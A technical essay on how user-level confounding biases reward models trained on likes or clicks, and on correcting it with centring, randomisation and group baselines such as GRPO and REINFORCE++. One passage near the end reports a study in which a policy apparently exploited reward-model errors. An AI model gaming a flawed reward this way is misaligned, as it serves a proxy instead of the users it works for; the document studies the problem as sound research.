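Facebook may show the paired ads to different people even though their targeting criteria are identical. The criteria fix who is allowed to see an ad, but Facebook's delivery system decides who actually sees it. MarTech's *Facebook releases several ad personalization capabilities* reports that Facebook described the multiple-text feature as varying the text according to individual preferences identified by machine learning. A difference in clicks could therefore come partly from the audience, although Jiang and colleagues attribute any difference to the body text because the ads are identical in everything else.

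In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) examine this problem, which is called divergent delivery. The system shows different ads to different mixes of people, even during an experiment. They measure it as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a person who sees text A belongs to a certain type, divided by the same odds for text B. A ratio of 1 means the mixes are the same.

A small difference in audience can matter a great deal when click rates are low. Suppose keen viewers click 5% of the time and others 1%, whichever text they see. If keen viewers make up 52.5% of text A's audience and 47.5% of text B's, an odds ratio of about 1.2, the click-through rates are 3.1% and 2.9%. This gap of 0.2 points comes entirely from the difference in audience, yet it is as large as the gain in AdLlama's trial.

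Divergent delivery can give the worse text a higher click rate. Suppose text A raises click rates by a tenth in both groups, from 5% to 5.5% among keen viewers and from 1% to 1.1% among the rest, but only 40% of its viewers are keen, compared with 60% of text B's. Text A's overall click rate is then 2.86%, and text B's is 3.4%. A reward model trained on this pair would learn to prefer text B, the worse text.

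Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in a 2018 experiment with recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Facebook showed 14 ads, all with the same audience settings, to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. Those ads differed in both pictures and wording. Changes in wording alone had smaller effects, with an audience that was 50.3% female for emotional wording and 49.2% female for rational wording.

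AdLlama's pairs also differed only in wording, so the Detroit results suggest a modest imbalance. But gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could see, and the delivery system uses much more information. Facebook's experiment also included people the system selected for an ad but didn't show it to. Comparing them with those who saw the ad gives a fair estimate of that ad's effect. The estimates for two ads still aren't comparable, because each applies to a different mix of people.

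*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) has much better data on hidden characteristics. Four of the five authors worked at Meta, and they compared audiences on age, gender, activity and 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarise each person. Across 181,890 tests of one ad campaign against another, 22% of the differences between audiences were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. In tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a control group that could not see it, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

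Many of the campaigns differed in budget or intended audience as well as in their ads. Large differences were less common among tests with the same budget, audience, bidding and goal, but they still made up 14.4% of the differences in campaigns aimed at purchases and similar actions, and 5.1% in campaigns aimed at awareness. A system that looks for likely buyers is more likely to choose different people for each ad. The 20 tests with the strictest settings, which aimed at awareness and showed each person the ad about once, had little or no sign of imbalance.

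Neither study examined the multiple-text feature. According to MarTech, Facebook launched it for campaigns aimed at website traffic, app installs and conversions, so AdLlama's pairs probably come from campaigns that are more prone to imbalance than awareness campaigns. The feature is also designed to adapt the text to the viewer. Some differences in clicks therefore probably come from the audience, though we can't tell how many.

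This may hardly matter to an advertiser, because a text that leads Facebook to find more willing viewers is useful. The trial measured that benefit together with the benefit of the wording. But a chatbot can't gain in this way, because its response doesn't determine who asked the question.

### Improvement over a human-written text

A company can avoid divergent delivery by randomly choosing which version each user sees. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with product titles on a large Alibaba shopping platform. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 items and tested them for two weeks against the item's human-written title, with each title equally likely to be shown.

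The objective was the generated title's click-through rate minus the human-written title's rate for the same item. The subtraction removes the effect of the item's popularity. If people click on a phone case 5% of the time and a sofa 1% of the time under their human-written titles, a generated title has to beat 5% for the phone case but only 1% for the sofa to score above zero.

The researchers paired each generated title that beat the human one with that human title, which gave them 500,000 pairs. They then trained the policy on these pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and gave each pair a weight:

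weight = 2.5 × (improvement / largest improvement for that item) × confidence

Suppose two titles for an item beat the human one by 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points. Before the confidence factor is applied, their weights are 2.5 and 0.625. But if only one title beats the human one, its weight is 2.5 however small the improvement. The weights therefore rank the titles for one item but don't show which items improved most.

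The confidence factor reduces the influence of titles that won by luck. Chen and colleagues ran an identical copy of the experiment on another group of users at the same time. They set confidence to 1 if the generated title won in both groups and to 0.5 otherwise. But when two titles are equally good, the one that won in the first group has about an even chance of winning in the second, so about half of these false winners still get full confidence.

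Luck is a serious problem here because many items had few views. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained separate models on pairs from items with different numbers of views, then tested them all on pairs from items with many views. The models picked the better title 52.3% of the time when trained on items with at most 100 views, 54.9% with 101 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500. An item with 100 views and a click-through rate of 3% gets about three clicks. If the human title gets none by chance, all five generated titles can easily appear better, because they are all compared with that same title.

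In a new test on a million other items, titles from the fully weighted method beat the human-written ones for 60.2% of items and raised the overall click-through rate by 4.76%. Training on the same pairs without weights gave 56.0% and 3.48%. Imitating only the best generated title for each item, without contrasting it with the human-written one, gave 52.3% and 0.92%.

The last result is a more direct test of the value of comparison than AdLlama's trial, because all three methods learned from the same two-week experiment. But it still doesn't test pairing directly, since imitation differs from absolute outcome regression and used only one winning title per item. After Alibaba adopted the full method across the platform, click-through rate rose 1.11% over human-written titles.

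### Differences that the pair does not share

Pairing removes the effects of what two responses have in common, but it can increase the bias from their remaining differences. Frisell and colleagues showed this for medical studies of siblings, including twins, in *Sibling Comparison Designs* (2012). Comparing siblings removes the effects of everything they share, such as their parents' income. But a confounder they don't share biases the sibling comparison more than it biases a comparison between unrelated people. If siblings are less alike in the confounder than in the exposure (the possible cause under study), the sibling comparison is always more biased.

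The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose 80% of the variation in warmth is between users and 20% is between responses to the same user. The company compares responses that each user received at different times. Users give more hearts in the evening, when the chatbot also happens to write slightly more warmly. Comparing each user's responses removes four-fifths of the variation in warmth, but not the evening effect. The same false credit for the evening hearts is now spread over one-fifth as much variation, so the time of day biases the estimated effect of each extra unit of warmth five times as much.

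In a simple linear model where the confounder influences the exposure, pairing multiplies this bias by

(1 − *r*c) / (1 − *r*w)

where *r*c is the correlation between the two responses in the confounder, here the time of day, and *r*w is their correlation in warmth. If the times are unrelated, the factor is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0.8) = 5. If the two responses usually come at similar times, so that *r*c is 0.9, the factor is 0.5 and pairing halves the bias. Pairing might still be worthwhile in the first case, because it also removes the bias from users' habits, which could be larger.

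Divergent delivery is more worrying for AdLlama because two texts for the same ad are often very similar, so even a small difference between their audiences can be large compared with the difference in wording. Randomly assigning viewers to the texts would avoid this bias.

Errors in measuring the exposure also bias the estimated effect more after pairing. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) explain why in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, a study of Swedish men. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in a test score, an ordinary comparison underestimates the effect of ability by 20%. Brothers share some of their ability but none of the random error. Their scores in this study had a correlation of 0.49, so comparing brothers would remove the shared 49% of the variation. Error would then make up 39% of what remains (0.20 / 0.51),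 and the estimate would shrink by 39%.

A smaller effect after pairing can therefore look like evidence of confounding when there is none. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 pairs of siblings with a real causal effect and no confounding. When measurement error made up 30% of the variation in the exposure and the siblings' measured exposures correlated at 0.4, about 90% of the simulated samples gave a statistically significant but false sign of family confounding.

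A company may use an automatic classifier to score the warmth of responses and then estimate warmth's effect on hearts. Two responses from one policy to the same prompt may be almost equally warm, so much of the measured difference between them could be classifier error. If warmth then seems to have no effect, the company can't tell whether users' habits produced the original link between warmth and hearts or classifier error hid a real effect. Generating one deliberately warm and one deliberately plain response to each prompt would increase the real difference and make the classifier's errors less important. A reward model doesn't usually have this problem because it reads the exact response.

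## Correcting for the user when only one response was shown

A company can make a same-context comparison from a single outcome if it knows what else the policy might have written. Centring takes the features of the response the user saw and subtracts their average over the responses the policy could have given in that context. The company can estimate this average by running the policy again, without involving the user.

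The invented chatbot writes warmly to devoted users 80% of the time, so a warm response to a devoted user is only slightly warmer than usual, while a plain one is much plainer. Casual users get warm responses 20% of the time, so for them a warm response is much warmer than usual and a plain one only slightly plainer. Centring measures whether responses get more hearts when they are warmer than usual for their context.

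### How centring works

1. Log the full context of each response, including the stored memory, along with the model version and sampling settings.
2. Give the same policy the same context again and sample several more responses, which no user sees.
3. Measure the features of these responses, such as warmth or length, and average them.
4. Subtract the average from the features of the response the user saw.
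5. Regress the recorded outcomes on these differences, using all the contexts together.

If φᵢ stands for the features of the response shown in case *i*, φ̄ᵢ for their average in that context and *R*ᵢ for the outcome, then

*z*ᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ᵢ

θ = (Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ *z*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

where θ is the estimated effect of one more unit of each feature. With a single feature, the second line is just Σ *z*ᵢ*R*ᵢ divided by Σ *z*ᵢ².

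In the example, warmth is 1 for a warm response and 0 for a plain one. The last column is the product of the three numbers before it.

| | Share of that user's responses | Warmth minus average | Average hearts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted, warm | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.30 | +0.048 |
| Devoted, plain | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.30 | −0.048 |
| Casual, warm | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.05 | +0.008 |
| Casual, plain | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.008 |

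The products sum to zero for both devoted and casual users, so the estimated effect of warmth is zero in each group and in any mixture of the two, whereas absolute outcome regression estimated it at 15 percentage points. Centring also detects real effects. If warmth raised everyone's chance of a heart by 4 points, the devoted users' products would be +0.0544 and −0.048. Their sum, 0.0064, divided by the average squared difference, 0.16, is 0.04, or 4 points.

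The shown response and the resampled ones come from the same distribution, so the differences between them average zero in every context. The offset that the user and prompt add to the outcome is multiplied by these differences, so its contribution also averages zero.

Resampling only a few responses shrinks real effects but doesn't create false ones. With four resampled responses, the noise in their average reduces the estimated effect to four-fifths of its true size. Including the shown response in the average, for a total of five, removes the shrinkage.

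The user offset still adds noise to each outcome. The company can reduce this noise by subtracting a prediction of the outcome based on the context alone. Subtracting 0.30 from each devoted user's outcome would cut the variance of their products by 30%. A poor prediction may not reduce the noise, but it can't introduce a bias toward warmth, because the same amount is subtracted whichever response the policy gives.

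A company can apply the same idea to a neural reward model. The company scores the shown response and the resampled ones, subtracts the average score from the shown response's score, and trains the model so that this difference predicts the outcome. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, adding a constant to every score in a context doesn't change the loss, but this method needs a real outcome for only one response. The formal guarantees below cover only effects that are linear in known features.

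### Origins in mobile health

Centring comes from research on contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly observes a context, chooses an action and sees the result of only that action. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) studies HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Up to five times a day, the app decides whether to send a suggestion, then counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. The step count depends on many things the app can't observe. The researchers therefore modelled only the difference a suggestion makes, and let the baseline, the number of steps someone would take without a suggestion, vary in any way.

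Suppose the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.6, and a user would walk 500 steps with it and 400 without. The method multiplies the step count by +0.4 if the app sent the suggestion and by −0.6 if it didn't. On average this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 500 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 400 = 24, and dividing by 0.6 × 0.4 gives the true effect of 100 steps. A single occasion gives an estimate of either +833 or −1,000, so the estimates are only useful when averaged over many occasions.

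Their guarantee concerns regret, the total reward an algorithm loses compared with the best possible policy. For *T* decisions and *d* features in the model of the effect, regret grows roughly as *d*²√*T*, however complicated the baseline is. The algorithm has to keep the probability of sending a suggestion between two limits, and its regret is measured against the best policy within the same limits. By replaying 33,797 recorded decisions rather than running a live trial, Greenewald and colleagues estimated that their algorithm would have raised step counts by 3.9% over sending suggestions at a fixed rate, compared with 1.6% for a similar algorithm without centring.

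Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, removed the need for a "do nothing" action and the limits on probabilities. Their formula is the one above plus a small term that stabilises early estimates. They make three main assumptions:

- the outcome is a linear function of known features, plus an offset, plus noise that averages zero;
- the offset is the same for every action, and nature settles it before the learner chooses;
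- the features, their effects and the offset all stay within known bounds.

Even if an adversary who has seen every earlier round chooses the offset within those bounds, the algorithm's regret is at most of order *d*√*T* log *T* with high probability. This nearly matches the best possible result without an offset. The average regret per decision therefore roughly halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. The guarantee depends on how the algorithm chooses actions, so a chatbot that samples from its usual policy gets the protection from offsets but not the bound on regret.

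This protection can reduce performance when there is no offset. In simulations without one, the algorithm did worst of the five that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested. When they added an offset, its performance hardly changed, while that of the other algorithms fell sharply.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues adapted the formula from Robinson's earlier regression method for observational data, where researchers usually have to estimate how likely each action was. A company that runs its own language model can sample responses from the model instead.

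### Offsets that change from visit to visit

*Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (Kim and Paik, 2019) applies centring to news recommendations on Yahoo's website. The offset in its model is a visitor's general tendency to click on any article, which may change with the visitor's mood or schedule. Centring needs only one outcome per offset, whereas fixed effects and conditional logit need at least two, so centring works for users who visit once or whose habits change.

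It also corrects for carry-over, such as the effect of tidy code on the next edit. Tidy code adds the same amount to the outcome of every edit the policy might make next, so that amount cancels with the rest of the offset.

*Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2025) proved a tighter guarantee for a fixed set of actions, with regret that grows with √*d* instead of *d*. A follow-up, *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, 2026), simulated a choice between options whose rewards shared an offset that varied between 0 and 2. A method designed for problems without offsets picked the wrong option in all 100 runs, while three methods that used centring never did.

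Kim also used real joke ratings from 50,699 people who had each rated the same eight jokes. The experiment drew one person at a time and revealed their rating of one joke. After 3,000 ratings, a centred method put the best joke first in 65% of runs, compared with 58% for plain averages. After 5,000, the figures were 69% and 58%. This is weaker evidence about confounding, because every joke got a random sample of people, so generous raters only added noise. The centred method also set how often each joke was shown, so centring may not explain the whole gain.

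### What the log must contain

Resampling gives the right average only if it repeats the process that produced the shown response. The policy must have drawn that response at random, and the company must be able to reproduce the policy's probabilities for that exact context.

Suppose the invented company forgets to log the stored memory. When the company resamples responses, the policy lacks the information that distinguishes devoted users from casual ones, so it might respond warmly to everyone half the time. Every warm response then gets a difference of +0.5 and every plain one −0.5, regardless of the user. The estimated effect of warmth is again 15 points, the same as without centring.

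The error grows if the policy without memory writes warmly only 30% of the time. The differences are then +0.7 and −0.3, and the estimate rises to 25 points. The differences no longer average zero even over the whole log, so the general level of hearts now inflates the estimated effect of warmth. Adding a constant term to the regression would only bring the estimate back down to 15 points.

Hidden routing, such as sending subscribers to a warmer model, causes the same error. If the log records which model replied, the company can resample from that model. If a filter replaces some responses before users see them, the company must apply the same filter to the resampled responses.

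*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives similar conditions for the related problem of comparing whole models when users choose their own. Someone who likes concise summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a company can estimate each model's value by replaying the models on logged contexts and running a small experiment that assigns models at random. The large log of users' own choices can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't necessary. Replay is valid if the logged context includes everything that affected the model's output except the model's own randomness.

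They limit their result to single exchanges, because in longer ones a user's hidden traits usually influence what the model writes. Centring can still handle these conversations one response at a time, since the earlier turns are part of the logged context. It then measures the effect of that response and whatever follows from it, not the value of using a different policy throughout the conversation.

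Reproducing the context is harder for a coding agent, whose response depends on the user's files and the tools it runs. The company also has to keep each version of the model, or resample before replacing it. Cursor's training may suit this fairly well, because Jackson and colleagues try to train each version only on responses it wrote itself, so the right version should still be available. They also say a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user, and centring requires simulating only the computer.

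The policy must also vary its responses, or every difference is zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any learner whose choices are predictable can lose reward on at least half of its decisions when an adversary sets the offsets. A policy that rarely varies its responses provides almost as little information as one that never does. If devoted users got warm responses 99% of the time instead of 80%, the company would need about 16 times as many of their outcomes for an equally precise estimate. Propensity weighting, another method that uses known response probabilities, has the same weakness.

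### Subtracting the user's past average

A simpler correction subtracts a user's average past outcome from each new one. It requires no resampling and no record of the policy's input. With enough history, the average approaches the user's usual rate of giving hearts.

Most users don't have enough history to estimate their average reliably. For a devoted user with five past outcomes, the standard error of the average is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 5), or about 0.20, nearly as large as the 0.25 gap between devoted and casual users. About 17% of devoted users would have given no hearts in five responses, and would look just like most casual users. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 outcomes. Averaging over a cluster of similar users would give a steadier estimate, but would treat everyone in the cluster as having the same habits.

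A longer history doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the average includes the effects of earlier responses. Suppose warmth really adds 10 points to everyone's chance of a heart. Devoted users have mostly received warm responses, so their past average is 38%, and casual users' is 7%. After the subtraction, outcomes look like this:

| | Warm response | Plain response |
|---|---|---|
| Devoted user | 40% − 38% = +2 points | 30% − 38% = −8 points |
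| Casual user | 15% − 7% = +8 points | 5% − 7% = −2 points |

Warmth adds 10 points in each row. But most warm responses went to devoted users and most plain ones to casual users, so the overall averages are +3.2 points for warm responses and −3.2 for plain ones, and warmth appears to add only 6.4. The correction has removed part of warmth's real effect along with the user offset.

A user's past average also depends on their past prompts. A user who usually chats about relationships may have a high average, so a good answer about train times will look poor by comparison. If the policy writes more warmly after a user sends a heart, warmth can look harmful here too.

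The past average is safer when used in addition to centring, as the prediction that the company subtracts from the outcome. It uses only outcomes from before the response, so subtracting it can't favour warmth. With only five past outcomes, subtracting it would reduce the noise by about 16% for devoted users but increase it by about 14% for casual users.

### Asking a simulated user

A language model can simulate a user's reactions to any number of responses in the same context. The simulated user and the prompt stay the same, so their offsets cancel in every comparison. But the response that gets the best simulated reaction may not be the one real users prefer. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of modelling error as a reason to train on real users instead.

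In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and judgments, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulators also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

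If simulated customers are simply too generous, subtraction cancels that like any other offset. A more serious problem here is that when the customer-service agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. If simulated customers don't object to mistakes, the simulator will score a faulty response too close to a good one, and subtraction can't correct that.

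*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The study recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company that relied on simulated users could therefore serve some groups worse than others without seeing the difference in its scores.

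Simulators do better when they have information about real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people got help with maths or writing a document. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages beat the original 58% of the time. Separate language models scored the conversations in both cases, so the experiment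 shows the value of realistic messages but doesn't test whether a simulator's approval is a good reward.

A company can check a simulator's scores against its own users by combining simulation with centring. It runs the simulator on the shown response and the resampled ones, and uses the scores as the feature. Regressing real hearts on the centred score shows whether users give more hearts to the responses the simulator scores higher. Centring removes the part of the score that reflects how generous the user is.

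## What group baselines do during policy training

A company can also compare responses during the policy update. Most current methods sample several responses to the same context and subtract the group baseline, which is their average reward, from each response's reward. This resembles the cancellation described above because the group shares a user and a prompt, and it removes anything the rewards have in common. Whether it keeps users' habits from influencing the policy depends on where the rewards come from.

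| Source of the rewards | False push toward warmth | What the baseline changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real hearts on the current policy's own responses | None on average | Reduces noise |
| Reward model from absolute outcome regression | Yes | Removes the shared part of the scores but keeps the false push |
| Reward model from valid same-context comparisons | None, apart from estimation error | Removes the arbitrary overall level of the scores |

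### Real hearts on the policy's own responses

Suppose the company uses no reward model and trains on the hearts themselves. The update multiplies each outcome by ∇ log π(*y* | *u*, *x*), the direction of change that makes response *y* more probable for that user and prompt. Let *g*(*u*, *x*) be any part of the outcome that depends only on the context, such as the user offset. Averaged over the responses the policy might give, its contribution to the update is

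Σ π(*y* | *u*, *x*) *g*(*u*, *x*) ∇ log π(*y* | *u*, *x*)

= *g*(*u*, *x*) Σ ∇π(*y* | *u*, *x*)

= *g*(*u*, *x*) ∇1 = 0

The second line uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The third line holds because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same standard derivation.

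In the invented chatbot example, suppose a single number controls how often the policy writes warmly to devoted users, through the usual logistic formula. The direction is then +0.2 for a warm response and −0.8 for a plain one, the same numbers that centring produced. The pushes from warm and plain responses therefore cancel as they did with centring, so the policy gradient in effect already includes it.

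Within each type of user, the pushes from warm and plain responses cancel, even though the training logs can make it look as if the policy is learning warmth. After the company subtracts the overall heart rate of 17.5%, warm responses have an average advantage of +7.5 points and plain ones −7.5. But each advantage is multiplied by the gradient of the response's log probability, which is small for a response the policy already gives often and large for a rare one.

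Here the user offset adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias them. The variance of hearts is 0.144 (0.175 × 0.825), and the difference between devoted and casual users contributes 0.0156 (0.125²), or about 11%. The rest comes from whether a user happened to react this time. Subtracting each user's usual rate instead of the overall average would therefore reduce the variance of the updates by only about 11%.

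Even if the average reward is known exactly, it may not be the best baseline. Han and Hu (2026) warn in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that it may be far from optimal. They note that variance is lowest when the baseline gives more weight to responses with larger log-probability gradients. These responses tend to be longer, and length is often correlated with reward.

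### When the cancellation fails

The derivation requires the update to use the same probabilities that produced the response. If the product gives the policy a stored memory of the user but the training code leaves it out, the update fails in the same way that centring does when the log lacks the memory. Hearts from devoted users then push the policy toward warmth as strongly as a real 15-point effect would.

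Old data cause a similar problem. Suppose the policy now writes warmly to devoted users 60% of the time, but the company trains it on responses from an earlier version that did so 80% of the time. The directions are now +0.4 and −0.6, and the offset contributes

0.30 × (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.06

This pulls the policy back toward 80%. If the share of warm responses to casual users has moved from 20% to 40%, their offset also pulls the policy back, but with a force of only 0.01. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, with old data, shifting the baseline by a constant amounts to adding some imitation of the old policy. The company is therefore training the policy to imitate the old one, six times as strongly for devoted users as for casual ones.

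The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each old response's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For devoted users, the ratios are 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for warm responses and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for plain ones, and applying them removes the pull. But large ratios make training unstable, so many systems cap them. With a cap of 1.2, the pull is 0.029, about half its uncorrected value.

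Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean removes the offset from the rewards, so constant shifts again have no effect on the update, even with capped ratios. With only one real outcome per user, there is no group mean, but subtracting a good prediction of the user's rate would remove most of the offset. When the data are old, a baseline therefore limits the offset's effect on the update as well as reducing noise. Even new responses can have slightly mismatched probabilities, because many systems generate text with one program and train with another.

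A company might instead keep only the responses that got hearts and train a model to imitate them. For the policy that wrote them, the first step of imitation is the same as a policy-gradient step with no baseline, so it adds no bias. Training another model on these responses does introduce bias. Devoted users gave six out of every seven hearts, so 71% of the kept responses are warm, compared with 50% of all the policy's responses. A new model that can't tell the two types of user apart would learn to write warmly 71% of the time.

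Dividing each response's contribution by its length also breaks the cancellation. Liu and colleagues found this division in GRPO and in all five open-source implementations of the older algorithm PPO that they checked. Suppose the company subtracts the overall heart rate, leaving devoted users' outcomes 12.5 points above zero on average and casual users' 12.5 points below. The division makes short responses count for more than long ones, so the policy learns to write shorter responses to devoted users and longer ones to casual users, even if length has no effect on hearts. Subtracting each user's own rate prevents this.

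### GRPO, leave-one-out and REINFORCE++

Several algorithms compute advantages without training a separate model to predict the reward. They differ in what they subtract and what they divide by. For a response with reward *R*ᵢ in a group of *G* responses:

- GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide. It also drops the division by length.
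- The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean reward of the other *G* − 1 responses.
- REINFORCE++ uses global normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it needs only one response per prompt.
- A variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean first, then normalises over the batch.

Suppose a group contains one right answer, with a reward of 1, and three wrong ones, with rewards of 0. Across the whole batch, rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting each group's mean from its rewards lowers the standard deviation to 0.4.

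| Method | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | +1.88 | −0.63 |

A user offset added to all four rewards would cancel in every method except plain REINFORCE++, which would carry it into the advantages. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still recommends the plain version when rewards for several responses are hard to get, as in training on live interactions. That recommendation suits real hearts, where the offset is only noise as long as the conditions above hold.

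Dr. GRPO's advantages are exactly three-quarters of the leave-one-out ones because each response's reward is part of its own baseline. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, derives the consequence. The rewards of the other responses are independent of this one, so subtracting them adds zero to the expected gradient, just as a user offset does. But the group mean also contains 1/*G* of the response's own reward, and subtracting that removes 1/*G* of its real contribution. The expected gradient is therefore

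(1 − 1/*G*) × the true gradient

or 75% of its proper size with four responses and 87.5% with eight. If every group has the same size, a slightly larger step makes up the difference. If groups vary in size, the smaller ones count for too little, and the leave-one-out baseline avoids this.

### A reward model that already favours warmth

Suppose a reward model trained by absolute outcome regression scores warm responses at 0.25 and plain ones at 0.10 because devoted users got most of the warm responses in its training data. The policy then writes two warm and two plain responses to one user. Their scores have a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.075, so GRPO gives each warm response an advantage of +1 and each plain response an advantage of −1.

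The subtraction removes the 0.175 that the responses share but leaves the error, which is the 15-point gap between them. The division then enlarges that gap. Two right and two wrong answers to a maths question would get the same advantages as these responses, so the policy learns to be warm as fast as it would learn to answer correctly.

Improving the reward model may help less than expected. If hints in the conversation reduced the false gain from 15 points to 7, the four responses would still get advantages of +1 and −1. A smaller error helps only when the responses also differ in other ways. Suppose one warm and one plain response are also better in substance, which adds 20 points to each of their scores. With a false gain of 15 points, warmth raises or lowers each advantage by 0.6, and substance by 0.8. With a false gain of 7 points, warmth changes it by 0.33 and substance by 0.94.

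Leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO don't enlarge the error in this way, but neither they nor global normalisation removes it. None of these methods separates score gaps that reflect a real effect from gaps caused by reward model mistakes.

A group baseline removes a user offset that the reward model has learned correctly. If the reward model's input includes the user's type, warm and plain responses to the same user get equal scores, so all the group-based advantages are zero. Global normalisation would give every response to a devoted user an advantage of +1 and every response to a casual user −1. If the policy's probabilities are conditioned on the full context, the effects of these advantages cancel on average, but they add noise to every update.

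Hu and colleagues saw possible signs of a policy exploiting reward-model errors when they trained a chat model against a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs. Under GRPO, the reward rose quickly, but the policy also moved quickly away from its starting point. REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt moved the policy much less and scored about the same on a chat benchmark (46.7 against GRPO's 46.8). The algorithms also penalise this movement differently, so GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation may not be the cause. Because the reward model was fitted to pairwise comparisons, the experiment also doesn't test the effect of user-level confounding.

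### A reward model trained on valid comparisons

In the invented example, a reward model trained on valid same-context comparisons gives warm and plain responses the same average score, so the policy update has no false preference to amplify. A group baseline works well with this reward model because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores in a context, and subtracting the group mean removes that level exactly. With plain REINFORCE++, the level would remain as noise.

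Dividing by the group's spread can still cause problems, because a correct reward model will often give responses nearly equal scores. Suppose it scores four equally good responses at 0.502, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.498. GRPO gives the first an advantage of about +1.3 and the last about −1.3, treating a tiny difference as a large one. If the scoring errors are random, these advantages are noise. If the model has a slight remaining bias toward some style, GRPO can give that bias full weight in any group without larger score differences. Skipping the division, or dividing by the spread of the whole batch, keeps small differences small.

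### How the group's spread changes the weights

With yes-or-no rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because the standard deviation is low when almost every answer is right or almost every answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the change exactly. If *p* is the success rate in a context, a method without the division maximises the average of *p*. With very large groups, GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, so a small improvement in *p* counts in proportion to

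1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

When rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, how often a user gives hearts affects how much each heart counts. Suppose one simulated user rates every response in a group. In a large group, the weight, which is one divided by the standard deviation, is about 4.6 for a casual user who gives hearts 5% of the time and 2.2 for a devoted user who gives them 30% of the time. An extra percentage point of hearts from casual users therefore counts about twice as much. In groups of eight, it counts only about a quarter more, because many casual users' groups contain no hearts.

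If warmth has no effect, the weighting doesn't create a preference for it, because warm and plain responses are equally likely to get the high and low advantages. The weighting matters when a change would help one kind of user more than another, or help one and harm the other. A company that wants to maximise total hearts should not divide by the group's spread.

The effect seems to vary in practice. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the most extreme problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found a smaller difference in actual training with groups of eight. Among groups that contributed any training signal, the average scaling factor was about 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones.

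Removing the division also doesn't necessarily change the final model much. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy on school maths with GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. On average, the two methods differed by less than the two Dr. GRPO runs did, and training lasted only 80 steps.

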